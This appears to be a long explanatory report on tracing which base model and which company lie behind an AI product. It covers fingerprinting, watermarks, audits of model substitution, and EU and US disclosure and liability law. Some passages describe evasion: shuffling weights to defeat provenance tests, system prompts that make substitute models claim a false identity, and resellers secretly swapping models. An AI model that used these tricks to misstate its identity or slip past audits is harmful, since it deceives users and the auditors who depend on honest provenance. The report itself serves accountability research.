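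That evidence matters most when people ask a model about politics, and much less when they ask Airbnb for a refund. It also supports naming American developers, since some of their models favour the companies that made them. The security concern is more specific, but a company's engineers and regulators are best placed to act on it. They would need to know the exact model and version and what the company uses it for, while a website notice might say only that the company uses Chinese AI.

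A rule designed to shame companies may also make labels less honest. According to VentureBeat, companies already have an incentive to hide a borrowed base model, especially a Chinese one. If a company would lose customers by admitting that it uses a Chinese model, it has more reason to rename the model or to buy from a supplier that doesn't say where its model came from. Penalties for false statements could offset this, but only if someone can detect such statements, and people discovered Cursor's omission through an identifier that the company forgot to hide. A rule that covered every base model would attach less stigma to naming any one of them. Under that rule, Cursor would also have had to name Kimi K2.5 at launch, just as it would have had to name Llama.

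## Can the maker of a model be identified without trusting the label?

A rule that makes companies name their base models needs a way to catch false names without relying on slips like Cursor's. Outsiders can try to identify a model from its parameters or its answers.

### Asking the model

Asking the model who made it is the simplest approach, but the answer is weak evidence. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a recent DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. Of the 41 models in *Just Ask* (2026), 11 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

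A model has no built-in record of its own history. Its answers about itself draw on its training text, which may include many answers by other companies' chatbots, and on its operator's standing instructions. A model giving the wrong name therefore doesn't prove that its developer copied another. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves, and concluded that the cause was often hallucination (making things up) rather than copying.

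Some newer models identify themselves more accurately. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* also tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and they named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. But whoever runs a model can easily override a right answer. In Tian's experiments, an instruction like one a reseller might write made every cheaper substitute claim to be the model the customer requested. If Bank D's app tells the translator that it is "the Bank D assistant", she learns only what it was instructed to say.

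### Comparing the weights

A tester who can get both models' files will find the best evidence in their parameters. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models began from separate random starting points. A developer that trains a model from scratch first sets its parameters to random numbers, and two developers will practically never draw the same ones. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model starts from that model's parameters and usually changes them so little that traces of the original random numbers remain.

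Two unrelated models will still resemble each other slightly, so the tester needs to know how much resemblance to expect by chance. Zhu and colleagues use the fact that the units in each layer of a model have no natural order. If someone shuffles the units and moves their connections with them, the model gives the same answers as before. The basic test has four steps:

1. Measure how closely model 1 resembles model 2, position by position.
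2. Make 99 copies of model 1, each with its units in a new random order, and measure how closely each copy resembles model 2.
3. Count the copies that resemble model 2 at least as closely as the original does.
4. Add one to the count and divide by 100. This gives the p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least this close if the models are independent.

If the models are independent, the original order has the same 1 in 100 chance of ranking first as each of the 99 shuffled orders. If Firm B fine-tuned Lab A's model, the units still line up, so the original order ranks first and the p-value is 0.01. The tester can choose the rate of false alarms by setting a threshold for the p-value. A tester who makes an accusation only when the p-value is 0.01 or lower will wrongly accuse about 1% of independent pairs.

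Because 99 copies can't produce a p-value below 0.01, Zhu and colleagues also use a faster method. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, checks whether the pairs fall in the same order, and combines the results from all the layers. They tried their tests on all 210 pairs from 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. The faster method's p-values for related models were too small for a computer's standard number format. One model was still easy to link to its parent after training on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of the original amount.

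A company that wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version by shuffling the units itself after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust test that first matches up the corresponding units. It still recognised related models after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch, but its p-values have no mathematical guarantee. Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, can also make identification harder. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that even the better fingerprinting methods gave quite different similarity scores for different models derived from the same pruned parent.

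Comparing models' weights no longer requires a research team. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts nearly three million, and over 60% of them state no parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that reads a small sample of a model's parameters and compares it with 37 well-known base models. In a trial on 15 models, the tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and it made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. These results are encouraging, but 107 pairs are too few to rule out a false-match rate of nearly 3%.

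Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error such a tool can produce. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between parts of a Huawei model, Pangu Pro MoE, and an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying. People argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which are roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

In the loan example, A's parameters are public but B's are not, so the translator and D can't run any of these tests. A court or regulator with the power to make B hand over its file could quickly find out whether B had started from A's model.

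### Comparing the answers

Without the files, a tester can still send prompts to a model and read its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compare a suspect model with its claimed parent and with several unrelated control models. They give every model the same random sentence openings, avoiding any with an obvious ending, and record only the next token. If the suspect agrees with the claimed parent significantly more often than with every control, they conclude that it derives from that parent.

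Suppose an investigator suspects that B's lending model derives from A's and uses a separate set of 1,000 prompts for each comparison. B's model agrees with A's 620 times out of 1,000, and with the closest control 540 times out of 1,000. The calculation runs:

- The agreement rates are 0.62 and 0.54, a difference of 0.08. The pooled rate is 1,160 / 2,000 = 0.58.
- If the true rates were equal, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.58 × 0.42 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0221.
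- The difference is therefore z = 0.08 / 0.0221 ≈ 3.6 standard errors.
- The one-sided p-value is about 0.00015, so chance alone would produce such a large gap in A's favour about once in 7,000 tries.

Testing against many controls gives chance more opportunities to mislead, so Nikolić and colleagues tighten the threshold. With ten controls, the strictest threshold is 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. The other nine controls agree with B's model less often than the closest one does, so their p-values are even smaller and the result passes easily. (Nikolić and colleagues reuse the same prompts for every model. This saves effort but makes the counts depend on one another, so a test for paired data would suit their design better.)

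The result is strong evidence that B's model agrees with A's more than with any of the controls on prompts like these. It doesn't mean there is only a 0.015% chance that B is innocent. It also doesn't show that B copied A, since the counts could be the same if A had copied B or both had started from an older model.

Shared training data can produce the same pattern without copying. If A and B both trained on a large collection of financial documents and none of the controls did, their models might agree unusually often. Using other models trained on financial text as controls would help.

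Distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing model's answers, is harder to deal with. The new model contains none of the old one's parameters, so Zhu and colleagues' weight tests classify the two as independent, while an output test may well indicate that one derives from the other. Both results can be right, because one test compares parameters and the other compares answers. This combination suggests distillation or shared data. A's name could still matter to the translator in that case, since a distilled model can pick up faults from the model it imitates.

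Some tests look for distillation directly. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs the imitator's parameters but not the original's. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) used only text from both models and was right every time in its own trial, which covered only one original and one family of imitators.

On two collections totalling more than 600 models, Nikolić and colleagues' test found 80–90% of the real derivations, and 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct. Using more prompts revealed more real derivations but also produced more false ones, because the test began to detect similarities with other causes. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the derivations it reported on the more varied collection were real. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial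 ones.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a newer method, which uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model reliably gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model seldom does. The method checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would be wrongly flagged, it caught 87.8% of related pairs, while Nikolić and colleagues' test caught 19.4%. Much of that gap came from differences in how the benchmark presented prompts to different models. When every model received prompts in the same plain format, Stemma caught 89.8% and the best older method caught 81.6%.

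Even a 1% false positive rate is a problem for a regulator that screens products in bulk. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 products use A's model. The regulator would correctly flag about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 99 others, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their score as the only basis for enforcement.

A model can also have several ancestors. B might have started from another firm's adaptation of A's model. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore produce a list of likely ancestors instead of a single name. When a model had two real ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 names on average. With enough prompts, the method guarantees a low chance of missing an ancestor, but it doesn't guarantee a low chance of listing a company wrongly.

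### Marks that a developer adds

The tests above rely on fingerprints, traits that arise naturally in training. A developer can also add a watermark, a mark it deliberately hides in the model before release. (Some researchers call these marks fingerprints too.) The method in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) hides a code identifying the owner in patterns in the model's answers. Almost all of the code remained readable after fine-tuning on three different datasets, and moderate pruning also did little damage to it.

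A watermark can survive distillation. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a distilled model inherited a detectable watermark even though only 5% of its 1,000 training examples came from the subject area where the watermark was hidden.

In the loan example, a watermark would work only if A had marked its model before B downloaded it. A would also have to run the check itself or share its secret questions with someone it trusted. Watermarks are therefore more useful to a developer protecting its property than to a customer who wants to know why a bank refused her.

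### Checking what an interface serves

A company may advertise one model and then run a cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, check for this by collecting answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the interface under test. Models answer with some randomness, so a single different answer doesn't prove that the models differ. The researchers instead test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

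It measures the gap with a statistic known as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of answers within each set with their similarity across the two sets:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the trusted copy, q and q′ are two from the interface, k scores how similar two answers are, and E means the average. (Some writers define the MMD as the square root of this.) Suppose B's real model recommends "refuse" for a borderline application 80% of the time and "approve" otherwise, but the model on C's servers recommends "refuse" only 60% of the time. Suppose also that k is 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones. Two answers from B's real model match 68% of the time, two from the model on C's servers match 52% of the time, and one from each match 56% of the time. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08,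 whereas identical distributions would give 0.

To get a p-value, the tester can pool the answers from both sets, split them at random into two new sets many times, and see how often the MMD is at least as large as the original. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues score similarity by counting the positions at which two texts have the same character. This takes little compute but can miss some differences. *AgentProv* (2026), which applies the MMD to an AI agent's choice of tools, notes that only certain similarity scores guarantee that an MMD of 0 means identical distributions.

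In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught 77.4% of alterations such as compression. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one company's interface to one model) that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven deviated from the versions Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A deviation isn't proof of fraud, because a host may have compressed the model to save money or set an option wrongly. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine hosts, as the paper discloses. All of that company's endpoints passed.

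More recent audits have looked at resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that sell access to leading models at a discount or in countries the developers don't serve. They compared answers from 24 endpoints at three of these services with the fingerprints of known models, and 11 endpoints (46%) did not match the advertised model. Two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash through these services answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's own interface. These results don't show that substitution has become more common since 2024, because the earlier audit covered established hosting companies.

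Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tried their methods on endpoints they had set up themselves. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the advertised model and missed 5% of those that served a substitute. Model equality testing wrongly flagged about 5% and missed about 19%.

A company that swaps the model for only some requests is much harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, gave older tests 200 requests each, of which about a tenth went to a substitute. Neither model equality testing nor a rank-based test ever detected the swap. The rank-based test compares each answer with about 100 from a reference copy, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. The new method counts answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. It detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most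 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints. But in one setting, where the substitute was an older version of the same model, it never detected the swap. It also needs the claimed model's parameters, so an outsider can't use it to check GPT-5.

Honest companies can also fail these tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 78% of complete substitutions and only 8% of honest endpoints with slightly different randomness settings, but also 61% of cases where the same model had been told to reason for more or less time. Long conversations are also a problem because a model's answers change with what came before. When Tian compared models' answers in long conversations with their own answers in new ones, a standard equality test rejected all nine models, each in at least 55% of attempts. Tian's solution is to send the same conversation to the official model several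 times and check whether the reseller's reply stands out. This method wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of substitutions after four replies.

### Records that travel with a model

Companies could avoid much of this investigation by passing on records that others can check, such as digital signatures. To sign a model, a developer computes a hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't prove who trained the model, because a company could download another developer's model, rename it and sign it as its own.

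An AI bill of materials, which the House committees recommended, would fill part of that gap. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software lists, now have fields for models and datasets. B could include the hash of A's model in its list, and others could check B's claim by comparing the weights of the two models.

A content credential is a signed record, attached to a model's output, of how that output was made. Under C2PA, the main open standard, the program that creates an image, video or document can attach this record, and some laws now require such metadata to include the provider's name. A screenshot does not include the record, and many websites remove it when someone uploads a file.

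*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological record that shows any tampering and links technical changes to the people who approved them. The paper describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. To investigate, the bank must know which version was running, what instructions it had and who authorised its release, but in many companies this information is scattered across emails and separate software tools. The proposed trail would start with the base model's name, version and source, and record each handover between organisations.

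Every one of these records depends on somebody in the loan example keeping it intact.

| Record | What it could show | Who could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A's signature | B downloaded the file that A released | B, because fine-tuning changes the file and A's signature no longer matches |
| B's signature | C received the file that B released | C, by running another file, since D sees only the answers |
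| AI bill of materials | B built on A's model | B, by leaving A out, or D, by keeping the list to itself |
| Content credentials | Which system wrote the refusal | D, by copying the answer into its app as plain text |
| Audit trail | Which version refused the translator and who approved it | B, by replacing the model without logging the date, or D, by not recording which version answered |

B can repair the first break by signing its own version and recording the hash of A's original. The audit trail would help the translator most, because only it connects her refusal in March to a particular version and to the people who approved it. The trail wouldn't have to be complete, since B can record where it got the model even though A has no record of the download. Ojewale and colleagues have written software to show that such logging is practical, but they haven't shown that companies would keep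 honest logs or let outsiders read them.

### When the origin is known

Even perfect evidence of a model's origin may not identify who is responsible for it. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2. If a stranger runs the leaked file and it harms someone, their test links Meta to the model, but it can't show whether Meta, Mistral, the person who leaked it or the stranger should pay compensation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could often work out which model a reseller's endpoint was probably running, but individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 reseller services they found, so a cheated customer might learn the model's name and still not know whom to sue.

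In the loan example, everyone involved has a known name. Suppose a court obtains B's file, a weight comparison links it to A's model beyond reasonable doubt, and D's log shows which version refused the translator's application. The translator would then know where the model came from, but not whether A had a duty to warn companies like B about lending, whether B had to test its model on self-employed people, or whether D had to let a human read her application.

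## How does European law assign a name and a duty to each company in the chain?

If the translator lives in the European Union (EU), three laws largely settle what each company owed her. The AI Act sets duties for companies that develop, sell or use AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies handle her personal data, and the new Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for injuries and damage that defective products cause. Each law has its own test for who is responsible, so Bank D can be responsible under one and Firm B under another.

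### Names on high-risk systems

Most of the AI Act's naming rules cover only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. Others have a use that the Act lists, such as hiring, policing or judging a person's creditworthiness, so B's lending model is high-risk. A company may exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. But this never applies to a system that profiles people, as B's does.

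Most duties fall on the provider, defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. B sells the lending model under its own name, so B is the provider.

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 16, which requires the provider to put its name and a contact address on the system or, if that isn't possible, on the packaging or in the accompanying documents. B offers its model through an API, so its name would probably appear in the technical documentation, which Bank D receives but the translator doesn't.

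*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that other companies in the chain have naming duties too. If B is outside the EU, it must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps B's contact details available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on sale. A European company that brings B's system to the EU market is an importer and must add its own name and address. A distributor must check that the names are there before passing the system on. A bank that buys an American lending model through a Dutch importer should therefore receive two names, but neither has to be the base model developer's.

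D's duties as a deployer mostly concern how it uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires D to follow B's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employee need not read every refusal, but D would struggle to show real oversight if nobody read any. As a lender, D must also assess the system's likely effect on people's rights before first using it, including which groups it may harm and how they can complain. A careful assessment might have raised the question of self-employed applicants.

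D must tell the translator that she is subject to a high-risk AI system, but it doesn't have to say whose. She can also ask D to explain the system's role in the decision.

### How a buyer becomes the provider

The provider's role can pass to another company. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways for this to happen:

- A company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
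- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

D would meet the first condition if it sold B's product to smaller banks as "Bank D LoanAssist". It might meet the second if it retrained B's model on its own customers' data, and the third if it used a general-purpose chatbot to assess loan applications.

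In the original example, D only shows the model's answers in its own app. It is debatable whether this counts as putting its name on B's system. Customers see only the bank's brand, but D could say that the brand belongs to its app and that it only uses B's system to make its own decisions. The contract also matters, because B and D may agree that B keeps the provider's duties despite the new name.

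If D does become the provider, B is no longer the provider of that system. This helps the translator seek redress, because a company she can easily find now has the full set of duties. But it makes a fault harder to trace across several banks, because if forty banks rebranded B's model, the labels would show forty different names.

B would still have to help its successor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, specifies that the first provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose the limitations and failures it knows about, and give access for testing. It also added fines for withholding this help. For large companies, these can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If B knew that its lending records contained few self-employed people, it would have to tell D. But a first provider can avoid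 this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The maker of a general chatbot could put that statement in its standard terms, and it would then not have to help a bank that ignored it.

Providers and their suppliers must also agree in writing on what information and assistance the supplier will give. Makers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. On a literal reading, Lab A needs a written agreement with B even though A doesn't know that B downloaded its model. Perhaps A's licence could serve as that agreement, but a licence written for every downloader would include little about lending.

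### What base-model developers must pass on

The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and often serve as base models. These developers must give companies that plan to build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers must also publish a summary of the training data.

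A may owe B much less than this. The Act waives the documentation for downstream companies if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The waiver doesn't apply to the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk". The Commission also defines "open" strictly in its July 2025 guidelines, so a licence like Kimi K3's, which requires large resellers to sign a separate agreement, probably doesn't qualify. The waiver makes some sense because anyone can inspect an open model, but B couldn't learn from the weights what weaknesses A had found in its own tests.

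Fine-tuning someone else's model doesn't usually make a company the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the same guidelines, the company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If A used 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its model, B would have to use more than 10²⁴ to cross that threshold. Fine-tuning on lending records might take 10²⁰, which is 10,000 times less. B therefore isn't the provider of a general-purpose model, although it is the provider of a high-risk lending system.

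Cursor's Composer 2 would exceed the threshold roughly nine times over, because its maker's retraining took about three times as much computing as Moonshot had used. If Composer 2 counts as general-purpose and is on sale in the EU, its maker is a provider whose duties cover only what it changed.

The Commission calls its threshold indicative. A company that fine-tuned a model as little as B did, but for a use the Act doesn't list as high-risk, would have the duties of neither a model provider nor a high-risk system's provider.

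The closest thing to a rule on naming base models is in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code's documentation form has fields for the developer's legal name and the names of any general-purpose models it used to build the new one. Developers fill in the form for regulators and business customers, and the code encourages but does not require them to publish any of it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the code, which covers who manages risk inside a company.

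### The public register

Providers of most high-risk systems with a listed use must register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires each entry to give the provider's name, address and contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, and the countries where it is available. It also requires a short description of the system's inputs and logic, but has no field for the base model.

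The public can search most of this database, but only authorities can see the entries for policing, migration and border control. The translator could look up B's lending model and find an address for complaints, but she would first need to know that D uses it, and she couldn't learn that from the database. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that public authorities must register the systems they use, while private companies need not. If a city's housing office had refused her a subsidised loan using the same software, she could have found the link in the database.

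A provider that considers its listed system exempt from the high-risk rules must register too, under the European Commission's *Article 49*. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this requirement. The July 2026 regulation kept it, describing registration as crucial for public accountability, but shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to summarise why they think the system is exempt or list the countries where they sell it. They must still give their name and the exemption they rely on, so a journalist can see who claimed an exemption but has less information for judging whether the claim is sound.

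### What applies in December 2026

Much of this is not yet in force. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the July regulation postponed the main high-risk rules.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation by general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
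| Registration in the EU database | Formally 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Names on high-risk systems, Article 25 and deployers' duties, for listed uses such as lending | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models also began on 2 August 2026.

A lending model probably doesn't have to be in the database until December 2027, although read literally, the Act has required registration since August 2026. The regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to register is in Section 5. That duty depends on the postponed sections, because Section 1 determines which systems are high-risk and the provider must upload a declaration that its system meets the requirements in Section 2. It is hard to see how B could make that declaration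 before those requirements apply.

Even then, B may have no duties for the model that refused the translator. The high-risk rules apply from December 2027, and they cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. B could therefore keep selling the same design to new banks after that date without adding a label. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but a private bank's system has no such deadline.

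Article 50, which requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, now applies, but it doesn't require anyone to say whose AI it is. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026), the Commission's guidelines on the article are meant to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. Knowing that the other party is a machine helps with some of these, but a fraudster could satisfy the article with a chatbot that discloses it is an AI and names no company. Other EU laws require online sellers to identify themselves, though fraudsters are unlikely to obey them.

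### The data controller and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and is more useful to the translator today. A controller that collects personal data must tell the person its identity and contact details, and must name the recipients of the data or at least describe their categories. D is the controller for her application because it decides what to do with her data. D must therefore identify itself in its privacy notice, but it may describe B there only as a "technology supplier", in which case she would have to ask D for B's name.

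The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. D may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, for example, but the translator can then give her side, contest the result and demand that a person review it. She can also get meaningful information about the logic involved. This rule seems to clearly cover D's practice of sending refusals that no person has read.

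A case involving SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, raised the question of how the law applies when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but it gave only a general account of its method, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

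In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against this argument in case C-634/21. Its reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. The GDPR's protections apply to a "decision" based solely on automated processing, and the word is broad enough to include calculating a score.
2. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score.
3. The bank would have to explain it but usually couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.
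4. This would leave a gap in the applicant's protection.
5. So the agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the bank "draws strongly".

Where knowledge was divided between companies, the Court assigned the duty to the company that had the relevant knowledge. In February 2025, it ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. It added that the person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used her data. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

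D draws strongly on B's recommendations, since it follows them without reading them. SCHUFA was clearly a controller, because it kept its own files on millions of people and calculated scores for its own business, but B could claim, as AI suppliers often do, to be only a processor. The duty to explain falls on controllers, so if that claim succeeds, D has to give the explanation and must get the information it needs from B.

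The law gives the translator more help with compensation. If B and D were both involved in the same unlawful processing and are both responsible for the damage, she can claim the full amount from either, and B and D then divide the cost between themselves. Neither law helps her against A, which never handled her application. Cloud host C is probably a processor that owes her little unless it leaked her data or ignored its instructions.

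### Product liability

EU law has made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products since 1985, whether or not they were careless, but it was never clear whether this covered software. The new Product Liability Directive makes clear that software is a product, including AI and software provided over the internet. According to a Reed Smith client alert, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026.

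The directive won't compensate the translator for the refused loan. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that she doesn't use for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes the same limit for AI agents: a company that sells one under its own brand must pay for harm to people even if it isn't at fault, but not for lost money.

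The directive does cover injuries caused by a defective app. Suppose D is instead a pharmacy that sells, under its own name, an app that recommends doses of medicine. B built the app on A's model, and the app recommends a dose that puts the translator in hospital. She must show that the app was defective and injured her, but she does not have to show that anyone was careless.

D is liable because a company that puts its name on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer counts as one. B is liable as the company that developed the product, and she can claim the full amount from either B or D. A might be liable as the maker of a faulty component. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it is uncertain whether this covers a large company that gives models away to attract business.

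Many claims could fail because a defect in a complex model is hard to prove, so the directive makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form. If the claimant still finds proof excessively difficult for technical reasons, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, as long as the presumed fact is likely.

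Liability without fault also closes part of the control gap, where everyone was careful and a learning system went wrong anyway. Makers remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates or learning under their control. But they can escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Matthias's lift company would certainly try this defence. Countries may exclude the defence under certain conditions, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will do so.

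The directive's rule for distributors may be the strongest naming rule in European law. If the injured person can't identify a liable company in the EU, she can ask the distributor that supplied the product to name one. The distributor has one month to name such a company or its own supplier, whereas the 1985 rules gave suppliers "a reasonable time". If it does neither, it is liable as though it had made the product. An online shop that sells an anonymous dosing app therefore has a strong reason to find out who made it before anything goes wrong. Naming an American developer with no importer or representative in the EU would not be enough.

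The rule works without an inspector or a label, but it can be slow for the injured person. Each distributor can satisfy it by naming the company that supplied it, so with three distributors in the chain, she could wait three months before reaching the importer.

The EU's member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were running late. In August, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Austria ended a consultation on its draft in November but still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), *Neue Produkthaftung*.

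In a country that misses the deadline, the injured person can't rely directly on the directive against a company, because a directive binds governments, not private parties. But national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. She might also claim compensation from the government for the delay, but this is slower and less certain than suing the pharmacy.

### The dispute over AI liability

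The Commission had planned a second law for losses like the translator's. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims under national law in which the injured person must prove fault. The directive would have let people ask a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system, partly to work out whom to sue. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. The translator could have used the first rule to get information about B from D. With the second, she would not have had to prove how a shortage of self-employed borrowers in B's records had produced her refusal.

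The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Opponents had argued that the directive was premature and unnecessary before the AI Act and the new product liability rules had taken effect, and that more rules would burden companies and discourage innovation.

The question returned to the European Parliament in autumn 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and argues for new rules. Jahangir adds that recent incidents involving AI agents, some during testing, had intensified the debate. The incidents during testing fall into a gap in the Product Liability Directive, because a manufacturer isn't liable under it for a product it has not yet put on the market or into service.

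Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist groups supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were divided. A Green member answered the argument about innovation by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The example is a poor one, since product liability already covers exploding chargers and will cover AI that causes similar damage. The case for a new law is stronger for people who lose money, credit or a job, because they must still rely on the GDPR, on discrimination law where it applies, or on national fault rules that vary by country.

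Opponents are right that nobody has yet seen how the existing laws work in practice, but waiting won't make the Product Liability Directive cover a refused loan, because it excludes purely financial losses by design. A revived AI Liability Directive wouldn't help the translator immediately either. Its presumption depended on showing that a company had broken a duty, and B's duty under the AI Act to use representative training data doesn't begin until December 2027.

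## What must be named under American, Chinese and British rules?

Outside the EU, no single law sets out what every company behind an AI product must disclose. American rules are scattered across credit, employment, health and consumer law, and several come from individual states. China makes many providers register with the government and tell users which registered model an app runs. Britain has a disclosure standard for public bodies and very little for private companies.

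### The American credit notice

If the translator lives in the United States, her best chance of learning Firm B's name comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The Act regulates consumer reporting agencies, which assemble or evaluate information about people and sell reports on them to lenders, insurers and employers. The rules on refusals are in the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes* and the sections after it. If Bank D refuses her even partly because of such a report, it must give her the agency's name, address and telephone number, along with any credit score it used. It must also tell her that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute its accuracy.

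This notice is close to an accountability label for a supplier. The person receiving it gets it when she needs it, and it names a company she has never dealt with and lists what she can ask it to do.

The notice must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. In the United States, the explanation has to come from D, although the EU's Court of Justice took a different view of SCHUFA's scores. A separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles the translator to D's specific reasons and requires D to tell her which federal agency supervises it, so she also learns where she can complain.

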